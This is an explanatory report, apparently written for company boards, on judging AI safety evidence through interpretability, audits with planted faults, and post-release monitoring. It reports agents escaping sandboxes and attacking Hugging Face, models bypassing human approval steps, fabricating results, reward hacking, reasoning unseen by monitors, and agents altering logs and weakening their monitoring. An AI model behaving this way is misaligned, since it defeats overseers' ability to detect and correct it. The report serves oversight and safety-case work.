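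### How researchers read a model's internal activity

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. As it works, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which means nothing to a human reader.

A probe turns an activation into a single score. To build a simple one for test recognition, researchers record activations on prompts that describe a test and on matched prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

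v = average activation (test) − average activation (no test)

To score a new activation, they multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add up the results. A high score means the activation resembles those from the test prompts.

Probes are quick and cheap, but they can track the wrong property. Suppose a supplier built a fraud probe from 100 forged letters and 100 genuine ones, and most of the forgeries were handwritten. The probe might detect only handwriting and still score well on similar letters. One of Anthropic's directions for test recognition has a similar weakness. Anthropic derived it from a single pair of sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and one about an AI having a conversation. Two outside researchers, Aranguri and Bloom, found that changing a model's activity along this direction may also change how friendly and chatty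 the model is, and Anthropic found the same in its own experiments.

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers study a model's activations without deciding beforehand what to look for, as they must with a probe. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a computer for files about how its task would be scored.

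The dictionary may lack the feature that matters, or a feature's label may mislead. Anthropic could not find features for Mythos 5's awareness of being graded, although two other methods detected it. In another case, features for secrecy and policy violation were active while Mythos Preview worked around a blocked permission. A separate method suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate, so Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting round a check rather than a sense of wrongdoing. A board that saw only the labels would probably have concluded that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

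*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate method that produces sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, much as a witness and a police artist succeed if the drawing resembles the face. Training does not directly reward the truth of each sentence, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Anthropic puts more trust in a theme that recurs across many tokens than in a single striking phrase.

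Researchers can also change an activation and watch what the model does. If h is the activation and v is a direction such as the one for test recognition, they replace h with

h + λv

where a positive λ strengthens the property and a negative λ suppresses it. Specialists call this steering. A strong push can make the output incoherent, and even a push in a meaningless direction can change behaviour. For comparison, Anthropic therefore also steers with control directions, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

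### Correlation, cause and mechanism

| Strength of evidence | What researchers have shown | Available for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | An internal signal tends to accompany a behaviour | Yes, for many behaviours |
| Causal effect | Changing the signal changes the behaviour | Yes, for some behaviours |
| Near-complete account | How the model gets from input to behaviour, in enough detail to predict new cases | Not for a model's goals |

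For some purposes, a correlation between a model's internal activity and its behavior is enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with classifiers that read the internal activity of two of its three versions on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is earning its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Even if nobody can explain why these tools work, they are useful if they separate bad cases from good ones often enough, which their owners can measure on known cases.

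To explain why a model misbehaves, researchers need to change what happens inside it and observe the effect. Anthropic did this using real work sessions in which Claude had, without permission, done something hard to undo. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step. They then had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue it while they steered the model by adjusting its internal signals for particular emotions. Steering toward calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration and paranoia did the opposite. Without steering, the calm signals were also higher just before destructive actions.

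The two results support each other, which makes this some of the better evidence of its kind. It also shows the risk of guessing what a signal means, since most executives would set an alarm for frustration rather than calm. But Anthropic only suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and think, so the mechanism is still far from fully explained.

No such account exists for a model's goals. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its research could not yet characterise a model's goals and reasoning comprehensively. It compared this with neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people either.

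### Measuring test recognition from the inside

In April 2026 Anthropic reported signs that Mythos Preview recognized it was being tested in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits. In most of those turns, the model's text didn't mention this. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work inside the company, the same method found signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The 0.3% figure roughly indicates how often the method flags recognition when nobody is testing the model, although false alarms could be more common in real work with higher stakes.

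The reported percentage depends on the unit counted. Signs that the model recognised a test without saying so appeared in at most 7.6% of turns, in 28.7% of separate conversations and in more than half of complete investigations, some of which ended with an open discussion of testing. A supplier that wants a small number will report the percentage of turns, so the board should ask which unit was used.

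Two months later, Anthropic compared three measures of whether Mythos 5 recognized that it was being tested: probes, written descriptions of its activations, and the model's own estimate, given afterwards, of how likely the conversation was to have been a test. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, so they probably track something real, but they agreed only weakly. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes showed about as much recognition as in real work, while the other two measures showed markedly more. A developer that had used only probes could have told its board that the model couldn't tell these tests from real work.

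### What happens when researchers suppress it

Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, then repeated the tests to see whether its behaviour changed. The Mythos 5 experiment used 200 scenarios, weighted towards those where models had often remarked on being tested. Anthropic tried three directions related to test recognition and five meaningless ones as controls.

Only one of the three had a clear effect. It came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when watched. Suppressing it made Mythos 5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify and in bypassing steps that required human approval. In the runs that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway.

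Anthropic called the overall increases in misbehaviour modest. Part of each increase could come simply from disturbing the model, rather than from the effect of recognition, because the controls changed misbehaviour by amounts Anthropic described as "comparable or smaller".

An earlier experiment, on an early version of Mythos Preview, gave a somewhat different result. Anthropic found that all three of its directions increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Even then, the model misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without any suppression. Two of the three directions came from the same kinds of contrast as in the later experiment, but the earlier experiment used ten times the strength. A result like this needs repeating on each new model, because the right direction or strength may not carry over.

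If suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested has little effect on its behavior, the recognition may matter little, or the researchers may have failed to remove much of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. It describes a model built to produce a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero, while changing its internal activations worked less well.

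*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another small effect that is hard to interpret. Suppressing test recognition in the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its self-preservation score, but strengthening recognition lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so recognition can evidently affect this model's answers. Words about testing appeared in only 0.8% of its answers before suppression, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

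The Anthropic experiments are moderate evidence that the model's recognition of tests was not hiding drastically worse behaviour, but weak evidence that it will behave the same in real use as in tests. Given the rise in bypassed approvals, the pensions company should enforce the clerk's approval in its software instead of relying on the agent to wait for it.

### Finding goals that someone planted

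The pensions company can insert deliberate errors to check whether its clerks notice. AI developers similarly give a model a hidden fault to see whether auditors find it. Anthropic reported four such exercises in February 2026.

| Model | Planted fault | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | A subtle misaligned trait | Human investigators found it and traced its cause | The only exercise in which the developers worked hard to hide the fault |
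| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Odd behaviours set by instructions | An automated audit found 7 out of 10 | One of the misses was passive underperformance in research |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment in four variants | The audit rated all four worse than their normal counterparts | Reviewers found lesser problems in the normal versions too |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A tendency to sabotage Anthropic in three variants | A person working with an AI auditor caught all three and cleared two harmless models | Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal it |

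Catching three out of three saboteurs proves little. By the formula for clean test runs, auditors who miss 63% of saboteurs would still have about a 5% chance of catching three in a row. The miss in the second exercise is also worrying because OpenAI later found the same behavior, quiet underperformance in research, in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to escape detection.

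These were tests of whole audits, and much of their success came from behavioural tests, so it can't all be attributed to interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested interpretability's contribution more directly by having AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations outperformed the baselines, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

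A model may still have a hidden fault after an audit finds nothing. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a fault, and the audit catches 70% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the fault and the audit would miss 30 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 sound models, so the chance of a fault after a clean audit is 30 in 930, or about 3%. That is a useful reduction, but it applies only if real faults are as easy to find as the ones planted to test the audit.

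Real faults may be harder to find, especially if they appear only in particular circumstances. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic judged that they would probably have found a misaligned goal that was active in many settings, but did not think they were likely to have found one that was inactive in the settings they studied.

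### How much weight it can bear

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Neurons are among a model's basic units, and each can be active in a positive or negative direction, called a "pole". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. He also said researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers.

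*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, collects a wide range of reactions. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI thought the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and his colleague roon hoped that alignment could now become a "normal science". Evžen Wybitul observed that much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling the work merely fine. For his part, thezvi considered it an important advance but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved, and he warned that the field had not gone from 1.7% to 90% of neurons on a like-for-like measure.

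The more cautious view is better suited to approving a deployment because, even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, a board needs to know what those neurons do together. Similarly, an auditor who knows the jobs of nine in ten employees still has to trace payments to find a fraud.

Even with better labels, results may be hard to interpret. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports steering an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please people. Both kinds of steering increased test recognition by similar amounts. A decision maker therefore can't tell from a rise in test recognition whether a model is scheming or just eager to please, although the two would call for very different responses.

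Anthropic gives evidence from a model's internals a supporting role. In February, it relied on several kinds of evidence about Opus 4.6 and ran most of its important behavioural tests both with and without suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. This is a sensible use of an imperfect tool, because the board can see how much the results depend on the suppression.

### What an executive should ask

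The first question to ask about an interpretability finding is whether the researchers predicted it before they looked, because a model has so many internal signals that some will seem meaningful by chance. Suppose a team has 100 independent probes, each set to flag the most extreme 1% of ordinary transcripts. An ordinary transcript then has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. During the Mythos 5 assessment, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution and presented the work as its own. The discovery was real, and Anthropic was right to follow it up, but it doesn't show that boredom is a reliable sign of cheating. The researchers would have to write down that prediction and test it on new transcripts.

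The next question is how often the tool errs on known cases. A good answer would be: "We planted the fault in 50 models and found it in 41. We also examined 50 sound models and wrongly flagged three." The answer should cover the version the company will deploy, or explain why results from another version still apply. In several of Anthropic's studies, researchers examined early versions of a model, and the final version may behave differently.

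A final question is whether the conclusion would hold without the internal evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which an early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run the game. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was knowingly inventing the result. Without those descriptions, a reader could still establish that the report was false, but would have much less reason to call it a knowing fabrication rather than a mistake.

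In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the incidents in its cybersecurity tests and did not regard the internal findings as signs of significant misalignment.

A trial with twenty clerks could be reasonable even if the pensions company has no internal evidence, because the case for it rests mainly on safeguards. If the board wanted to remove those safeguards, it would have to rely much more on the agent's own tendencies, and current interpretability could not justify that.

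## What monitoring can promise after release

The safeguards around the pensions agent can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the company adds a monitor, a second model that compares each draft with the letter and the pensioner's records. Late on a Friday afternoon, it flags a draft that would send a pension to a stranger. Someone still has to read the flag, decide that it is right, block the payment and look for other drafts with the same fault.

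### An alert has to be faster than the harm

| Step | What happens | Longest time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The draft reaches the log that the monitor reads | 1 hour |
| Flag | The monitor marks the draft as suspicious | 10 minutes |
| Review | A member of staff reads the alert | 64 hours, from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. |
| Action | A manager suspends the agent and blocks the payment | 4 hours |
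| Recovery | Staff find and correct similar changes | 48 hours |

In the worst case the chain takes almost five days. If the company pays pensions at 6 a.m. on Monday, the money leaves before anyone reads Friday's alert. A faster monitor would hardly help, because the flag accounts for only ten minutes of the delay. Weekend cover could save more than two days. The company can also hold the first payment to any new account for seven days, so that the whole chain can finish before the money leaves, though some pensioners will be paid late.

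AI developers have the same problem with faster systems. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. At Anthropic and OpenAI, monitors reviewed internal coding agents' work only after a session had ended, about 30 minutes later in OpenAI's case. By then a colleague might already have accepted the code. Monitoring of this kind supports a claim that the company will find out about problems, but not that it will prevent them.

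Finding out can also take much longer than half an hour. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, gives examples from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

### Recall, false alarms and coverage

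Three numbers describe how well a monitor detects problems. Recall is the share of harmful events it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Coverage is the share of all activity it examines.

Suppose one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor with full coverage has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million interactions:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
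|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 106 is real, because the 1% of harmless interactions that the monitor flags far outnumber the harmful ones. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take about 1,680 hours to read. If the million interactions happen in a month, that is full-time work for about eleven people. A company that can read only 1,000 alerts, and can't tell which matter most, would reach about nine of the 95 real ones. It would then act on about 9% of the harmful events, even though its monitor has 95% recall. The number of reviewers therefore belongs in the safety case next to the recall figure.

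The same monitor would suit the pensions company quite well. With 100,000 letters and 36 wrong drafts a year, it would produce about 34 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, or roughly four alerts per working day.

Large operators need further checks between the monitor and the reviewers. If a second check keeps 80% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive 76 real alerts and 200 false ones. They can read that many properly, but the share of real problems that reach them has fallen from 95% to 76%. OpenAI uses several such layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the later ones can compare an agent's records with outside evidence, such as network logs, before they alert anyone.

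It is hard to measure the share of events a monitor catches, because the events it misses leave no record. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and those cases are probably the easiest to catch.

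Developers also test monitors on made-up attacks, and the results depend heavily on who makes up the attacks and how. The UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. The institute's paper *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) warns that a low miss rate could therefore give false confidence. A board should ask how the supplier produced its test cases, and preferably have someone else produce a second set.

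Random checks can also help estimate how many harmful events a monitor misses. OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that its probes clear and sends it to the next layer of monitoring. If that layer finds four harmful events in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 80. If it finds none, the probes could still have missed 58, because there is about a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁸) that none of 58 missed events would appear in the sample. The pensions company could do the same by phoning 5% of the pensioners whose changes the monitor cleared.

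A monitor's coverage, the share of activity it examines, also needs checking. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI put its coverage of internal coding traffic at about 99.9%. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then tested the monitoring system. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that they found around 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures may not cover the same period. Still, if a monitor catches 95% of the harmful events in the activity it examines, but examines only 90% of the activity, it will catch about 86% of all harmful events, assuming the unexamined part is no worse than the rest. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found and is still working on one.

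### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks often looked for a way to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. On July 11, they began an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and about 700 of them took part. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and used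 AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for these tests, according to Diario TI. The monitors therefore had no coverage, so their recall made no difference. OpenAI had also disabled certain safeguards so the results would reflect what the models could really do.

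OpenAI had a warning before it learned of the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), agents overloaded an internal software service on July 4 and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the fault and deleted the messages that agents had left there, but four days later a new group of agents was communicating again. OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked the company to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because of the attack.

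### What the replay adds

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and ran the recorded behaviour through the new system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in.

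Catching a known incident in a replay is weaker evidence than catching one that the monitor's builders have never seen. OpenAI strengthened this system after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. Similarly, a student who has studied the answers to last year's exam should do well on it, but that mark is little evidence of how they would do on this year's. The recorded agents also couldn't change their behaviour in response to the new monitor.

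The replay also tests only the start of the alert process. According to Diario TI, false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other alerts wait for working hours, and those from internal coding traffic don't page anyone. Tests like the ones in July seem to fall under the working-hours rule, and July 11 was a Saturday. An alert that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday and wasn't read until 9 a.m. on Monday would wait 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. OpenAI can already pause some work automatically after a critical alert. It is also developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed such an alert within 30 minutes, which would remove much of this delay.

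The real escape in September is better evidence, because it happened during live training and people acted on it. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened security. But this is one success that OpenAI chose to publish, and the company has not published detection rates. A more convincing test would have outsiders stage incidents without warning, including at weekends, and count how often someone stopped the system in time.

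Customers get a different monitoring service from the one OpenAI uses internally. NDTV Profit reports that the external version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation and alert the customer's own security team where the system supports this. It covers only some ways of connecting to the model, and privacy commitments can limit what it can monitor. The pensions company should ask its supplier in writing whether monitoring covers its setup, and assume that its own staff will have to read the alerts.

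### Models are becoming harder to monitor

A recall figure can also go out of date. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour, and it depends on the model as well as the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

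One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't check reasoning that a model does without writing it down. This ability may well keep growing as developers build stronger models, even if nobody wants it to.

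Models can also control their written reasoning more easily than before. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an earlier study in which 13 models followed instructions to alter their reasoning in 0.1% to about 15% of cases. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were told to do this, so the results don't show how often they would do it unprompted. AISI found that models still struggle to control their reasoning over tens of thousands of words.

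In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so these figures don't estimate how often the released model would escape. They are still strong evidence against relying on a record of actions alone.

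*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study, found that reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions worked better than reading its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But Astra sometimes writes much less when told that someone is monitoring it. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year written reasoning will very probably no longer do the job developers now give it. OpenAI also uses probes, which don't depend on what the model writes, but it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

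凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. Their written reasoning remained readable in these cases, which suggests that such attempts can be detected, but it doesn't show that the agents' permissions were safe. The pensions agent should have no access to its monitor's settings or logs, and the company deploying it should keep a separate record in the payment system, where the agent can't edit it.

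A fall in the number of alerts is hard to interpret, since the agent may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more misconduct. Training can make misconduct harder to detect. If developers lower a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. For this reason, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample.

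### What a monitoring claim should contain

"We monitor the system continuously" tells a board almost nothing. A claim that it can use looks more like this:

| Element | Pensions example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Every draft; each night IT staff compare the number of drafts with the number the monitor checked |
| Tested recall | The monitor caught 46 of 50 forged letters written by outside fraud investigators |
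| Response time | At most 69 hours from a wrong draft to a blocked payment, weekends included; first payments to new accounts wait seven days |
| Authority to stop | The duty manager or a named deputy can suspend the agent without asking anyone, and clerks then work by hand |
| Harms it can't undo | Money that a criminal has already withdrawn; private details that have left the company |
| Triggers | Numbers that suspend the agent or reopen the case |

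Companies often don't make clear who has the authority to stop an agent. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that public documents named a role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit had finished, but none that could withdraw it. Someone inside the company may well have that power, but staff need to know who it is before an alert arrives. The board should also make sure the company can suspend the agent in practice, because a company that has let its clerks go can't return to manual work at short notice.

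An alert comes too late for harms that nobody can undo, unless it stops the action. The company has to prevent these harms by other means, such as the block on releasing payments. If the safety case relies on monitoring to prevent them, the board should refuse the deployment or limit it to work where such harms can't occur.

### Setting the triggers

The company should set its triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month. It should suspend the agent the first time certain events happen. One is the agent releasing a payment by itself, which would mean the main safeguard has failed.

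For ordinary mistakes, the company needs a trigger, meaning the number of wrong drafts in a month that will reopen the case. At 36 errors per 100,000 letters, it should expect about three wrong drafts a month. If the trigger is four, chance alone will reopen the case in about one month in three, and people will soon start ignoring the alarms. If the trigger is eight, chance alone will reopen it in only about 1% of months. If the new fund's handwritten letters raised the average to a little over eight a month, as in the earlier example, a trigger of eight would have about a 59% chance of being reached in the first month and an 83% chance within two. A board that finds two months too slow can choose a lower trigger and accept more false alarms. These figures assume that the company finds nearly all the wrong drafts, and the random telephone checks can help it judge whether it does.

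The monitor also needs its own triggers for review. The company expects about 86 alerts a month, so a month with fewer than 50 should prompt someone to check whether the monitor is still working. An alert that nobody reads within the promised time should count as a failure, even if it was a false alarm. A new version of the agent should also trigger a review of the monitoring claim, because a monitor set up for the old version will keep applying outdated rules to the new one.

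Thresholds tend to loosen over time. Help Net Security describes staff under pressure removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and permission exceptions accumulating, although each decision seems sensible at the time. The pensions company can let its managers tighten a trigger whenever they like, but only the board should be able to loosen one.

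## How the kinds of evidence support or undermine one another

Much of the evidence in a safety case depends on other evidence. For example, the pensions company's trigger of eight wrong drafts a month makes sense only if the agent normally gets about 36 letters in 100,000 wrong, a rate the company would estimate by running the agent on last year's letters. If those letters were easier than this year's, both the estimate and the trigger will be wrong, even though nobody made a mistake in the monitoring.

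| From | To | What it provides | What its failure removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Monitoring | A normal error rate for setting triggers | The means to tell a bad month from an ordinary one |
| Evaluations | Red-team findings | A picture of what the model can do | The reason for searching in one place rather than another |
| Behaviour under changed conditions | Evaluations | A measure of how far scores carry over to real work | The grounds for applying a score outside the test |
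| Behaviour under changed conditions | Interpretability | A check that probes still work on unfamiliar text | Confidence in the probes after launch |
| Red-team findings | Evaluations | New tests, built from attacks that worked | Cover for failures that nobody expected |
| Red-team findings | Monitoring | Staged attacks that measure recall | Knowledge of how much the monitor misses |
| Interpretability | Evaluations | A check on whether good test behaviour was sincere | Part of the grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use |
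| Interpretability | Monitoring | Probes that don't depend on what the model writes | Warning of problems that never reach the text |
| Monitoring | Behaviour under changed conditions | A test of the assumptions about live use | Warning that the system has left its operating envelope |
| Monitoring | Evaluations | Real failures that the tests missed | The chance to correct the tests |

The four forged letters that fooled the agent are useful to the people who run the accuracy tests only if the fraud investigators share them. The company also has to avoid tuning and testing its monitor on the same material. If it tunes the monitor on the investigators' letters and then reports that the monitor catches 46 out of 50 of them, that figure is weak evidence that it will catch new forgeries.

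*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes several of these links in a real product. Google's researchers wanted probes that could detect misuse. A new design helped the probes handle long inputs, but they worked broadly only when the researchers also trained them on varied kinds of text. Without tests under changed conditions, Google could have released a probe that worked mainly on text like its training examples. Pairing the probes with classifiers that read the text itself gave the best results for the money.

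### When two pieces of evidence count as two

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, each of which supports a claim by itself, from complementary ones, each of which covers part of it. If an alternative argument fails, the other still gives the claim some support, but if a complementary argument fails, part of the claim has none. The five branches of the pensions case are complementary, because accuracy on honest letters can't make up for weakness against forged ones. The case for approving the agent therefore depends on all five branches, though a board that receives five folders of evidence may think each one is a separate reason to approve.

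Safety engineers call a set of alternative arguments for the same claim a multi-legged argument. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its owners had to support a claim about how often the software in the reactor's main protection system would fail when needed. One leg was based on the quality of the design process, and the other on direct examination of the finished software.

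Suppose each of two legs alone gives 90% confidence in the claim, leaving 10% doubt. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so confidence rises to 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think the legs of real arguments are unlikely to be independent. For example, if one leg is a proof that the software has no faults and the other is a long run of tests, a single test failure also refutes the proof. They also cite a study of physicists, who spent more than a century measuring constants such as the speed of light and checking each other's work, and were still overconfident about their accuracy.

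Adding more evidence of the same kind has a limit, which Bloomfield and Littlewood show with a protection system that passes 4,603 tests without a failure. By the formula for clean runs, the testers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But this assumes that the tests resemble real demands. If the testers are only 99% sure of that, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their doubt about doubles:

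0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

More tests shrink the first term but not the second, which can be much larger for AI. If a team is only 80% sure that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, then on this cautious reckoning no number of similar tests can remove the remaining 20% doubt.

A further piece of evidence helps most if it doesn't rely on the assumption in doubt. Telephone calls to pensioners after launch would find wrong drafts whether or not the agent had recognised the supplier's test, so they count as a second piece of evidence about its accuracy. Another 300 letters from the same supplier mostly wouldn't count, because they rely on the same assumption. Asking a different team to mark the original 300 guards against marking errors, but it can't correct for a poor choice of letters.

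In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked through an idealised safety argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on mathematical checking. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. They also found that a leg with entirely good results can sometimes lower overall confidence. Something like this could happen at the pensions company. If the agent made no mistakes on 100,000 old letters when everyone expected dozens, people would suspect that it had seen the answers and would start to doubt every other test that used those letters. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether such effects occur when real experts judge real systems.

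For frontier AI, the benefit of multi-legged arguments is still mostly unproven. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected it to be very hard to reach high confidence in a case where every claim has to hold, and suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more safeguards fail for the same underlying reason. An office with two backup generators in one basement can lose both in a single flood.

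Suppose the pensions company's clerks and its monitor each miss 10% of forged letters. If their misses are independent, 1% of forgeries get past both. But both compare the draft with the letter, so a forgery that looks perfect may well fool both. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, written β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that have a common cause. If q is the chance that one safeguard fails, the chance that both fail is about

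βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, which defeats both safeguards at once. The second is the chance that each fails for its own separate reason. If 30% of failures are shared, the result is

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

A gang that sends 400 forged letters would get about 14 past both safeguards, instead of the four the company would expect if the safeguards were independent.

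| Arrangement | Forged letters that get past every safeguard |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, no shared failures | 1.0% |
| Two safeguards, 30% of failures shared | 3.5% |
| Three safeguards with the same shared failures | 3.0% |
| Two safeguards, after halving the shared failures | 2.0% |

A third safeguard of the same type adds little protection, because the forgeries that get past the other two also get past it. The company would gain more by fixing the shared weakness, for instance by having both the clerks and the monitor check whether the new account already receives someone else's pension.

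People often guess at β, the share of failures that have a common cause, but the company could estimate it by testing the clerks and the monitor on the same 1,000 forged letters. If each misses 100 and their failures are independent, about 10 letters should fool both. If 35 do, β is roughly 30%.

When a developer relies on many layers of protection, a board can't judge their combined effect by counting them. Google, for example, protects Gemini 4 Argon with classifiers, probes and monitors that read the model's written reasoning, among other things. A board needs to know which attacks get past several of these layers.

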